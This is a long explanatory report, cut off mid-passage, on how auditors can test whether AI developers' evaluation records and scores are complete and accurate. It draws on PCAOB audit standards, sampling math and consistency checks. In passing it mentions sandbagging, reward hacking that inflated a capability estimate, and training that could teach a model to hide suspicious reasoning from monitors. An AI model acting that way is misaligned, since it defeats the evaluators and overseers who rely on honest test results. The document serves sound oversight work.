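# Testing whether AI developers' evaluation data is complete and accurate

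## What auditors mean by complete and accurate company data

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm. A developer usually runs these tests, called evaluations, on its own computers and publishes a score. Anyone outside the company who wants to check that score has to start with material the developer made, such as log files, test questions, program code and tables of results. Here, "auditor" means any such outsider, whether an accounting firm, a nonprofit evaluator or a government body.

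Much of what financial auditors examine comes from the company whose accounts they are checking. They use the term "information produced by the entity" (IPE) for data or reports that the audited organisation made and that serve as audit evidence. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), calls this "information produced by the company". Before relying on it, the auditor has to establish that it is complete (everything that belongs in the records is there) and accurate (the records match what happened).

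Suppose a developer gives its model 120 hacking tasks, lets it try each one five times, and reports that it succeeded in 186 of the 600 attempts, or trials, a score of 31.0%. The developer said beforehand that it would consider the model dangerous at 40%, so 31.0% is good news. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether the data behind it are complete and accurate. The data are complete if the 600 trials are all the trials that belong in the count, and accurate if the model really did succeed in 186 of them and fail in the rest.

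### A list of purchases

Suppose a manufacturer gives its auditor a list of 400 machines bought during the year. The auditor picks 40, finds the invoice for each, and inspects the machine. If all 40 match the list, that is decent evidence that the list is accurate, meaning that the machines on it exist and cost the listed amounts. It is not evidence that the list is complete, because a machine left off the list had no chance of being selected. Even checking all 400 would not solve this problem.

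To find the missing machine, the auditor has to start from payments on the bank statement or machines on the floor and look for each one on the list. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, says more generally that the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether the auditor designed the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

An incomplete list can also hide fictitious entries. The PCAOB staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) warns that an auditor who doesn't test whether a list of asset purchases is complete may miss fictitious purchases as well as errors. For instance, a company could enter an imaginary machine in its ledger and leave it off the list it prints for the auditor. The auditor would discover this by comparing the list's total with the ledger's, but not by sampling from the list. The staff's example for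 accuracy is pension data. An auditor who checks a pension liability using the company's file of plan members, without testing the file, may not notice that the liability is wrong.

### What the standard requires

Paragraph .10 of AS 1105 requires an auditor who uses information produced by the company to test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. A control is a routine or technical safeguard that prevents or catches errors in the records, such as a rule about who may alter a database. The auditor should also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose of the audit.

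People tend to forget that last requirement, the level of detail, but it matters a good deal for AI results. The invented developer's 186 successes could come from 37 tasks that the model solved every time and one that it solved once. They could also come from all 120 tasks, with 66 solved twice and 54 solved once. Both patterns give a success rate of 31.0%, but in the first the model can solve only 38 of the tasks, while in the second it can solve every task if given five attempts. Anyone worried about an attacker who keeps trying would want to know which pattern occurred. A summary table with a single percentage can therefore be complete and accurate but still too coarse to use. Amendments to the standard in 2024 put new emphasis on this level of detail (Federal Register, 2024).

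The standard also ranks evidence by quality. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally better than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than second-hand evidence. An auditor can never conclude that a control works just by asking staff. Stronger procedures include recalculation, in which the auditor redoes the arithmetic on the company's own data, and reperformance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure that company staff carried out.

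### Outside information that passes through the company

Some of the information a company gives its auditor comes from outside the company. For example, a purchase order comes from a customer, but the auditor often sees only the electronic copy in the company's system. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, paragraph .10A requires the auditor to understand where such information came from and how the company handled it, including any changes it made. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information and what effect the modifications had, or test the controls over receiving, storing and processing it.

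After firms asked for guidance on how far this goes, the regulator issued its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (PCAOB, 2025). Under the statement, inspectors will not object to a missing test if the auditor has concluded that there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. PCAOB staff published illustrative examples two weeks later (PCAOB, 2025).

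A great deal can happen to outside data in transit. One case in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) concerns a communications company that bought in, or otherwise obtained, customer usage data from an external party. The company adjusted the data, uploaded them to its own system, later extracted some of them, and used the result to spread certain costs over time. KPMG tested no controls over whether the adjustments were reasonable. It did test the automated upload and extraction, but without examining how anyone had configured or programmed them. (The inspectors cited the standard on internal controls; paragraph .10A had not yet taken effect.)

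An AI auditor faces the same situation when a developer hires an outside evaluator and then forwards the evaluator's results. An auditor following .10A would ask who sent the file, who received it, and whether anyone at the developer dropped rows, relabelled tasks or changed a grade. The simplest test is to get a second copy directly from the evaluator and compare the two. If the evaluator kept a hash of the original (a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes), the comparison takes seconds. Because the check is so easy, an AI auditor has little reason to rely on the 2025 concession and argue that tampering is only a remote possibility.

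A faithful copy of a badly run evaluation would still pass this test. Appendix A, also in AS 1105, fits that problem better. It covers specialists whom the company employs or engages, and an evaluator under contract to a developer looks more like one of them than like a customer sending in a purchase order. The auditor must evaluate the specialist's data, assumptions and methods, and assess whether fees, contract terms or other ties let the company influence the findings. The more influence the company has, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence should be. The auditor must also test the accuracy and completeness of any data the company supplied to the specialist.

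### The inspection record

Auditors have often done this work badly. PCAOB inspectors review parts of selected audits each year, and when they believe they have found a deficiency, they send the firm a written notice called a comment form. PCAOB staff reported that about 17% of comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company data or of other data and reports. This is a share of comment forms, not of audits, and it includes problems with testing data from service organisations, which are outside firms that process records on a company's behalf.

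The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit of a company that recorded its revenue after subtracting customer discounts. Deloitte used a company report to test one of the discount programmes but did not test whether the report was accurate, although it had marked revenue as a fraud risk. The PCAOB (2026) also found that BDO USA used customer activity data from a client's computer systems without enough testing, even though the client had already identified serious weaknesses in the controls over those systems. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) describes audit teams that looked for fraud by picking accounting entries from a population whose completeness they had not sufficiently tested.

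Later figures are reported for individual audit firms. They count only deficiencies serious enough that, in the inspectors' view, the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The reports distinguish between using untested data in the auditor's own tests of the accounts and neglecting the controls over data that the company's controls depend on. The Ernst & Young figures come from the PCAOB (2026) report on that firm.

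| Failure and firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used in the auditor's own tests: BDO USA | 9 of 29 audits | 6 of 30 | 5 of 29 |
| Data used in the auditor's own tests: Ernst & Young | 8 of 59 | 5 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Data used in the auditor's own tests: Deloitte | 3 of 56 | 2 of 63 | 1 of 64 |
| Controls over data: Ernst & Young | 9 of 51 | 10 of 59 | 1 of 59 |
| Controls over data: KPMG | 8 of 52 | 5 of 58 | 3 of 56 |

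The last two rows count only audits that also covered the company's internal controls. The PCAOB (2026) reported that untested data or reports were among the most common deficiencies at Grant Thornton in 2025, when nine of 27 audits had a serious deficiency of some kind. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) does not list this deficiency among the most frequent, but some of the firm's audits may still have had it.

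Failure to test company data has become rarer at the firms for which figures are available. Overall deficiency rates, which cover every kind of serious audit failure, fell sharply over the same years. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) gives a combined rate for the four largest firms of 26% in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. However, the overall rate is not a measure of data testing. At BDO, audits with any serious deficiency fell from 25 to 10 between 2023 and 2025, while those with untested data fell from nine to five. Untested data therefore featured in about a third of BDO's deficient audits in 2023 and in half of them in 2025, though these are small numbers.

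It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000, but leaves open whether the auditing, the inspection methods or the regulator's posture changed. The regulator cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year or between firms, because it picks most audits for their risk and inspects a different mix each time.

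### Why the failure recurs

The inspectors' cases suggest some reasons for the omission. The most obvious is that an auditor who checks 40 machines from an incomplete list sees nothing in the results to show that the list is incomplete. A report from a company's computer system also seems neutral, so it takes some effort to ask who wrote the query behind it and which records the query left out.

Auditors may also have to test a long chain of controls. In another KPMG case, the auditor tested a control in which company staff compared spending with the budget. The comparison relied on system reports, which were reliable only if a second control governed changes to the system that produced them. KPMG selected that second control for testing but only asked whether it applied to these reports. Each step back adds work and feels more remote from the number people care about.

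Auditors also get weak feedback when they skip this test, because a deficiency of this kind does not mean that the accounts were wrong. PCAOB staff note that when firms go back and do the missing work, it may confirm the original opinion, and only in some cases does it uncover a material error. An auditor can therefore skip the test for years without any problem coming to light. The same staff credit the recent improvement partly to better training of junior employees, closer supervision and more time working together on site. This fits the idea that the test is easy to neglect more than it is hard to do. Someone reviewing a folder of 600 tidy AI transcripts could easily neglect it too.

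### How an AI evaluation produces data

An auditor needs to know the sequence of steps that produces the records behind an AI score to see where data could go missing or become inaccurate.

The developer starts with a test set, which consists of tasks and a way to tell whether the model succeeded at each one. In a typical hacking task, the model might have to break into a practice server and retrieve a secret string of characters that matches the one in an answer key. Software called the harness gives the model the task and tools such as a command line, returns the results of its commands, and ends the attempt when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or steps. The model tested is one checkpoint, a saved version of its weights (the numbers set by training), and a developer may have many checkpoints with similar names. A run is one execution of the evaluation over its set of tasks.

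For each trial, the harness stores a transcript, the record of what the model received and produced. A grader then decides whether the trial succeeded. The grader may be a few lines of code that compare the model's output with the answer key, a person, or another AI model that reads the transcript. Its verdicts become item scores, in the invented case 600 ones and zeros, and a script adds them up to produce the summary table, which shows a total of 186 out of 600. The public often sees only that table, and the developer decides how much of the rest an auditor can see.

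| Stage | Completeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Are all 120 tasks in the file? | Are the answer keys right? |
| Harness | Does the auditor have all the code and settings in use that day? | Did the tools and limits match the developer's description? |
| Model | Is there a record of every checkpoint that went through the evaluation? | Is the tested checkpoint the one in the claim? |
| Transcripts | Is there one for every trial that started, including those that crashed? | Do they match what the model received and produced? |
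| Grader | Did every trial get a verdict? | Are the verdicts correct? |
| Item scores | Are there 600? | Does each one match the grader's verdict? |
| Summary table | Does it cover every run that belongs in it? | Do the item scores add up to 186? |

Errors become harder to see as they carry through to later records. If the answer key for one task contains a typo, the grader will fail the model on all five trials, even when it broke in successfully. The later records will still agree with each other, and the totals will add up correctly.

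Much of this will be familiar to an auditor from accounting, but rerunning an AI evaluation can change the result, unlike rechecking the amount on an invoice. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same unchanged model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. If the invented model's true success rate is 31%, and luck affects each trial independently, the success rate measured over 600 trials has a standard deviation of up to 1.9 percentage points. A rerun at 29% or 33% would be unremarkable, so a result that differs from the developer's does not by itself show an error.

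An AI auditor can also rerun an evaluation on the same tasks for the cost of the computing time. This is a more direct form of reperformance than a financial auditor has, because nobody can repeat last year's sales to check the total. But the developer can rerun the evaluation too, say six times, and publish the run it likes best, which for a test of dangerous abilities would be the one with the lowest score.

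Evaluation data lacks anything like double-entry bookkeeping, which is the hardest difference from financial data to make up for. Accountants record each sale twice, once as revenue and once as cash or money the customer owes, and the two sides have to balance, so deleting one side leaves a visible gap. Leaving out the whole sale keeps the books in balance, but the customer's payment still appears in the bank's own records. An evaluation run has no second entry, so if a developer deletes the folder that holds it, the remaining folders show no gap, and no customer or bank has a matching record.

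## From a published claim to the list of records to ask for

The invented developer claims a score of 31.0%, below its danger threshold of 40%. An auditor can't test that claim yet because it leaves out which version of the model the developer tested, with what tools, and how many times the developer ran the evaluation. So the auditor first writes the claim out in full and asks the developer to confirm it.

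A full version of the claim might read as follows. The developer set a danger threshold of 40% before testing began. It then ran one named checkpoint on the 120 tasks in one version of the test set, using one version of the harness with stated tools and limits. The model attempted every task five times, the grader passed 186 of the 600 trials, and no other trials belong in the count. Each part of this claim is testable because a record could contradict it.

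OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators report much the same details. These include the kind of claim, the tasks, the model and its safeguards, the harness, the budget (in tokens, attempts, time and money) and the methods used to get the model's best performance.

### Whether developers make claims that anyone can check

A score with a numerical threshold is among the easiest safety claims to check, but Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, objects that developers seldom make claims precise enough to verify. For example, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), criticized the claim for not being precise about which tasks counted as complex. METR also wanted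 Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators organise their assessments around verifying or falsifying developers' claims about safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it a "confirmatory assessment" when an outsider checks a conclusion the developer has already reached.

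Apollo does not wait for developers to supply the claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that it thinks every developer must be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
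- Someone would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

OpenAI has since agreed to let Apollo assess versions of all four.

This answers part of Cotra's objection, because an evaluator can draft a claim and ask the developer to endorse it. Some claims will still be vague. One documented attempt would refute the claim that the model never attempted subversion, but people could easily dispute what would refute a claim that "strong" evaluations "suggest" something. Even the "never" claim can be checked only against the records of internal use, which may not include every attempt.

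The same approach works for the 31.0%. If the developer confirms the full version, the auditor knows what to test. If it confirms everything except the statement that no other trials belong in the count, the auditor knows to look first for trials that were left out.

### Tracing the 31.0% back to its sources

The auditor works backwards from the published figure. The first record behind it is a file of item scores, which should have 600 rows, 186 of them marked as successes. Rows could be missing, or someone could have replaced a few trials with reruns, keeping the total at 600. The scoring script could also have counted a crashed trial as a failure. The auditor can detect these problems from the file only if each row gives the task, trial number, start time and reason the trial ended, as well as the verdict.

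An auditor should be able to trace each score to a transcript. A transcript can be missing or cut short, or the developer may have replaced the model's reasoning with a summary. The auditor needs the original log, since exporting it to another format can drop error messages. Transcripts also show whether a model refused a task or failed at it. A model that refuses to attack a practice server gets the same zero as one that tries and fails, but the refusal is poor evidence that it lacks the skill. OpenAI recommends that reports state how many trials were compromised by refusals.

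The harness can change the score without leaving an obvious sign in any one transcript. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. A developer that described the larger budget but set the smaller one could report a much lower score with every transcript intact. The settings file saved with the run would show the mismatch, but a description written later for the published report would not.

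The auditor next examines the test set. The developer might have started with 150 tasks and removed 30 as broken, leaving the 120. If the model had solved many of those 30, removing them lowered the score. Leaving broken tasks in can also lower it, because no model can solve a task whose essential files are missing. The auditor needs the change history and the removed tasks to check how removals affected the score, and the task files and answer keys to find broken tasks that remain.

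Finally, the auditor needs to check which checkpoint was tested, because the developer may have tested an earlier and weaker version than the one it released. File names are weak evidence, but the auditor can compare a hash of the tested weights, made when the run started, with a hash of the released weights to see whether the files are identical. If they differ, the auditor needs to know what training took place in between.

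The threshold needs a record as well. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) counts test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of the evidence that a system complies with its rules. If the developer had raised its threshold from 30% to 40% after seeing the result, the reassuring claim would be misleading even if the records of all 600 trials were complete and accurate.

All these records concern a run the auditor already knows about. To find a run the developer left out, the auditor needs a run register and something to compare it with, such as records of computing time.

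### The request list

The list below asks for each record at the level of detail that the later tests require.

| Record | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Claim and threshold | The full claim, confirmed in writing; the dated document that set 40%, with any later changes |
| Run register | Every run of this evaluation on any checkpoint of the model, including failed, stopped and unreported runs |
| Computing records | Usage logs or bills for the testing period, directly from the cloud provider if there is one |
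| Item scores | One row per trial, with task, trial number, start time, reason for ending and verdict; the script that made the summary table |
| Transcripts | Original logs of every trial, with unsummarised reasoning, tool output and error messages |
| Grader | The code, instructions or grading model in use that day; a list of verdicts that anyone changed by hand |
| Harness | The exact code version and the settings file saved with the run |
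| Test set | Task files, answer keys and change history; removed tasks, with results and reasons |
| Checkpoint | Hashes of the tested and released weights; a description of any training between them |
| Staff | The people who ran the evaluation, graded it and wrote the summary |

The auditor should also request the query used for anything that staff extracted from a database. A query that selects runs with the status "completed" will leave out every run that someone stopped halfway.

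The auditor should get the whole set of records before saying which ones it will examine. Otherwise the developer's staff could edit the chosen transcripts before handing them over. If the developer can't release all 600 transcripts for security reasons, it can first give the auditor a hash of each one. The auditor then picks its sample, reads those transcripts on the developer's premises, and checks them against the hashes for changes.

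### How much error the claim can bear

Some mistakes in the records would not change the conclusion. If one successful trial is missing, the true score is 187 out of 601, or 31.1%, still well below the 40% threshold. Before testing, the auditor should work out how much error it would take to reach that threshold, because that determines how thoroughly to check the records.

At a 40% success rate, 600 trials would include 240 successes. The developer reported 186, which is 54 short. Three kinds of error could close the gap:

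| Error in the records | Number needed | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials left out | 90 | (186 + 90) / (600 + 90) = 40% |
| Successes that the grader marked as failures | 54 | (186 + 54) / 600 = 40% |
| Failed trials that don't belong in the count | 135 | 186 / (600 − 135) = 40% |

The figure of 90 is a minimum because it assumes that the model succeeded in every omitted trial. If it succeeded in a share *q* of them, reaching the threshold would take 54 / (*q* − 0.4) omitted trials, which is 270 at a 60% success rate and 540 at 50%. Omitted trials with a success rate below 40% could never raise the overall success rate to the threshold.

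Errors of different kinds add up. Each omitted success narrows the 54-trial gap by 0.6 trials, each misgraded success by 1, and each wrongly included failure by 0.4. So 30 omitted successes and 36 misgraded ones would together close the gap, though neither group would alone. An auditor who allows the full tolerance on every test could therefore pass them all and still miss a breach.

The tolerance also depends on what the developer promised. The calculation above pools all trials, but the developer's policy may apply to the highest score from any single run. In that case, one hidden run with 240 successes in 600 trials (40%) breaches the policy, even though the pooled rate for the two runs is only 35.5%. This is another reason to settle the wording of the claim before opening the files.

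### Which way the errors are likely to lean

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a low score on a danger test. Even without any cheating, its staff may look for a bug, and find one, when a score is surprisingly high, but not check a comfortably low score in the same way. For the 31.0%, the auditor should therefore concentrate on errors that would make the model look weaker than it is, such as missing successes, wrong answer keys, refusals, tight budgets and broken tasks. A model may also deliberately underperform when it recognises a test, which evaluators call sandbagging.

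When a high score is good news, the developer is tempted to leave out failures instead. If the same developer advertised its 31.0% to security firms as better than a rival's 28%, the auditor would search for missing failures, and 65 of them would be enough to bring the score below 28%. The auditor would also check for contamination, where the model has already seen the answers, and for reward hacking, where it gets credit through a loophole in the task or the grader. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans roughly 13 hours, and that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes that came from reward hacking.

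Auditors can check safeguard claims the same way as capability claims. A developer that reports how often its safeguards stopped attacks would like that rate to be high, so the auditor looks for successful attacks left out of the results and for tests that gave attackers unrealistically weak tools. OpenAI warns that safeguard tests can understate the danger if they ignore the custom harnesses that real attackers could build.

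### How many records to check

Reading all 600 transcripts may be possible, but an auditor with several evaluations to cover will usually take a random sample. The sample size depends on what the auditor wants to be able to conclude if it finds no errors.

Let *p* be the share of records that are wrong. A record picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* records picked independently are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the error rate is as high as *p*, and the usual standard is a chance of no more than 5%:

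(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, this gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records without an exception to support an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For *p* = 1%, it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. If the population is only 600, sampling without repeats reduces the 299 to 235, which is enough to rule out six or more errors (1% of 600) with the same confidence.

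The tolerance is a better basis for choosing *p* than a round number. Misgrading could push the invented model to the threshold only if at least 54 of its 414 failures (13.0%) were really successes. Putting 13.0% into the formula gives a sample of 22. If an auditor draws 22 of the failed trials at random and the model really did fail in all of them, that is decent evidence that misgrading alone does not hide a breach. Drawing 22 from all 600 trials would give weaker evidence, because about seven of them would be successes, where this error can't occur. The auditor would take more than 22 in practice, to leave room for other kinds of error that count against the same tolerance.

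The formula also assumes that the auditor picks each record separately. A wrong answer key affects all five trials of a task, so an auditor who picks 12 tasks and reads all 60 transcripts has checked only 12 items for that error, not the required 59. If all 12 are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the error rate is below about 22%.

These sample sizes hold only if the auditor finds no exceptions, because even one exception raises the limit on the error rate. As with the list of machines, even 299 perfect transcripts are no evidence that the list they were sampled from is complete.

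### What developers have let auditors see

No developer is known to have handed over everything on a list like this one, but access has grown a good deal since 2025. That year METR relied partly on assurance checklists. It listed the assumptions its analysis depended on and asked the developer whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. METR did this first with OpenAI for the GPT-5 evaluation, and then with Anthropic for the review of the sabotage report.

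The Anthropic checklist had ten assumptions. One was that no training had silently reduced the model's relevant abilities. Another was that METR's access was good enough to draw out performance comparable to the best anyone had seen inside the company. To check for misrepresentations, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, and got permission to interview staff who had not seen them. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one such employee, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

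A checklist is a formal way of asking staff, which financial auditors rank among the weakest kinds of evidence, but it can still catch errors if the auditor follows up. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not directly verify the estimates it received of the growth in computing power between models. The ten assumptions did not include that Anthropic had disclosed every evaluation run, so an auditor of the 31.0% would have to add that one.

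Outside testing also often covered only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An auditor with only that access can test the released model but can't see earlier runs. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

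In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. For an auditor worried about missing runs, such access is useful mainly because it allows a search for records that nobody thought to offer.

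OpenAI's arrangements, announced in November 2026, are narrower. The company signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. It includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. These items cover much of the request list but don't include a register of every run. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

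The terms differ between assessors. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Attestation helps an auditor because it turns an employee's informal remark into a statement the company is accountable for, but the rule also gives the company a say over which remarks are published.

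Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in December 2026. Transluce staff will see selected alignment evaluations and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

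An assessor can thoroughly check the accuracy of the selected evaluations without learning what the unselected ones contain, so the check doesn't establish completeness. METR's first assessment at OpenAI has a similar limit. It covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints and transcripts within it. METR is therefore well placed to describe that run but not the others.

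In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale for such differences, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible in January 2026.

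A scale of this kind could encourage people to judge an audit by how much access the developer gave. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the necessary objection in its title. Six people with staff accounts could read transcripts for months and still not know whether runs were missing, because they hadn't compared the run register with the computing bills. But an auditor with a precise claim and no access can't compare anything either. The objection is a good reason to plan the tests before negotiating access, so that the auditor asks for the records those tests need.

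Evidence can also reach the auditor but not the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to say so. Transluce plans to report which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. An auditor of the 31.0% figure could likewise publish its request list, with each item marked as received, partly received or refused.

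## Recalculating the published tables

Once the file of item scores arrives, the easiest test is recalculation, which means redoing the developer's arithmetic. The PCAOB standard on audit evidence suggests testing every item, not a sample, where a computer can do the work, as it can when adding up 600 rows.

Recalculation takes the grader's verdicts as given. Finding out whether they are right means regrading the stored transcripts.

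### Rebuilding the table from item scores

The auditor should write a new script, because rerunning the developer's script would repeat any mistake in it. The new script first checks that the file has 600 rows and 120 task names, that each task has trials numbered one to five, and that every row has a verdict. Checking the trial numbers is necessary because a file with the right number of rows and task names can still contain one task six times and another four times.

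The script then rebuilds each cell. Suppose the developer's table also splits the tasks into three categories:

| Category | Tasks | Successes / trials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking websites | 60 | 111 / 300 | 37.0% |
| Breaking encryption | 36 | 54 / 180 | 30.0% |
| Taking programs apart | 24 | 21 / 120 | 17.5% |
| All tasks | 120 | 186 / 600 | 31.0% |

The bottom row pools all the trials. Averaging the three category scores instead would give 28.2%, because the 24 hardest tasks would count as much as the 60 easiest. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but only the pooled one matches a claim about 600 trials.

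The choice of denominator can matter even more. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Averaging the same total error over tokens gives the model Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47, while averaging it over words gives 8.79.

The most likely dispute about the denominator of the 31.0% is whether to include trials that crashed or ran out of time. If the practice server crashed in 24 of the 600 trials, counting those as failures gives 31.0%, and leaving them out gives 186 out of 576, or 32.3%.

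Researchers differ in how they handle such trials. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each draw on several mental abilities, treats answers cut short by infrastructure faults as missing. For GPT 5.4 on its "X-High" setting, 2.3% of attempts failed, which was enough to lower its simple average below that of the "High" setting. X-High scores higher on the benchmark's main measure, which ignores missing answers. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) instead counts a model as having failed if it uses up its output budget. The researchers recorded this rule as a departure from their protocol and noted that regrading did not change the finished scores.

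A server crash shows nothing about the model's skill, so it is reasonable to leave that trial out, whereas a trial that runs out of a budget the developer stated in advance can fairly count as a failure. But leaving trials out can distort a score, for instance if long, difficult tasks crash more often. The auditor can avoid this argument by calculating the worst case, in which the model would have succeeded in all 24 crashed trials. Its score would then be 210 out of 600, or 35.0%, which is still below the 40% threshold.

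This works only if the auditor can tell which trials crashed. Batzner and colleagues compared official results from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, with their own reruns. The official records for one reasoning test contained empty answers from the Pythia models, each scored zero. In the reruns, the same models gave answers and scored low, but above zero. An auditor should therefore look for empty answers among the 414 failures.

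Rounding matters less, except near a threshold. A model with 239 successes out of 600 would score 39.8%, below the 40% danger line, but a memo in whole percentages would show 40%. Comparing the number of successes with 240 is safer.

### Percentages that cannot occur

An auditor can find some errors without any raw data. Each trial either succeeds or fails, so the number of successes is a whole number, and only certain percentages are possible. If a developer reports *r* percent from *N* trials, rounded to one decimal place, there must be a whole number *k* of successes with

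*N*(*r* − 0.05) / 100 ≤ *k* ≤ *N*(*r* + 0.05) / 100

A reported score of 31.3% can't come from one pass over 120 tasks, because *k* would have to be a whole number between 37.50 and 37.62. With 37 successes the score is 30.8%, and with 38 it is 31.7%. For 600 trials, *k* must lie between 187.5 and 188.1, so 188 successes would give 31.3%. The invented developer's 31.0% can't come from a single pass over 120 tasks either. If the developer's published description mentions only one attempt per task, either the description or the score is wrong.

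The idea is familiar in psychology, where many studies ask people for whole-number ratings. If 20 people each give a rating from 1 to 7, the average must be a multiple of 0.05, so an average of 3.47 is impossible. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) named this check after "granularity-related inconsistency of means" and tried it on 260 recent articles from leading journals. Of the 71 articles they could test, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible average, and 16 contained several. The same test applies to a success rate, because it is an average of ones and zeros.

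An impossible figure doesn't prove dishonesty. Someone may have skipped a question, just as a crashed trial may have dropped out of the denominator. Nor is a possible figure strong evidence that the score is right, as the share of printed percentages that could occur shows:

| Trials | Whole percentages | One decimal place | Two decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 120 | 100% | 12% | 1.2% |
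| 600 | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% |

With 120 trials and percentages reported to one decimal place, a typing error that produced a random percentage would fail the check about 88% of the time. With 600 trials it would fail only 40% of the time, and with 1,000 it would always pass. The check also can't detect a made-up number of successes if the percentage is calculated correctly from it.

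The test is even weaker when a score is an average of averages. If the developer had averaged its three category scores, the possible results would be less than 0.02 percentage points apart, so any score with one decimal place would be possible. Partial credit also weakens the test, because the total number of successes no longer has to be a whole number.

### Checking several scores together

Developers often report several scores for the same test, and each score limits the values the others can take. In *mlscorecheck*, Kovács and Fazekas (2023) give an example with 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases. In AI safety, these could be 100 dangerous and 1,000 harmless requests, given to a filter that should flag only the dangerous ones.

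The filter's sensitivity, the share of dangerous requests it catches, is 0.81, so it caught 81. Its accuracy, the share of all requests it classifies correctly, is 0.8464, which means 931 correct answers out of 1,100. It must therefore have let through 850 of the harmless requests and wrongly flagged 150. These counts determine every other score. The F1 score, for example, combines sensitivity with the share of flagged requests that really are dangerous:

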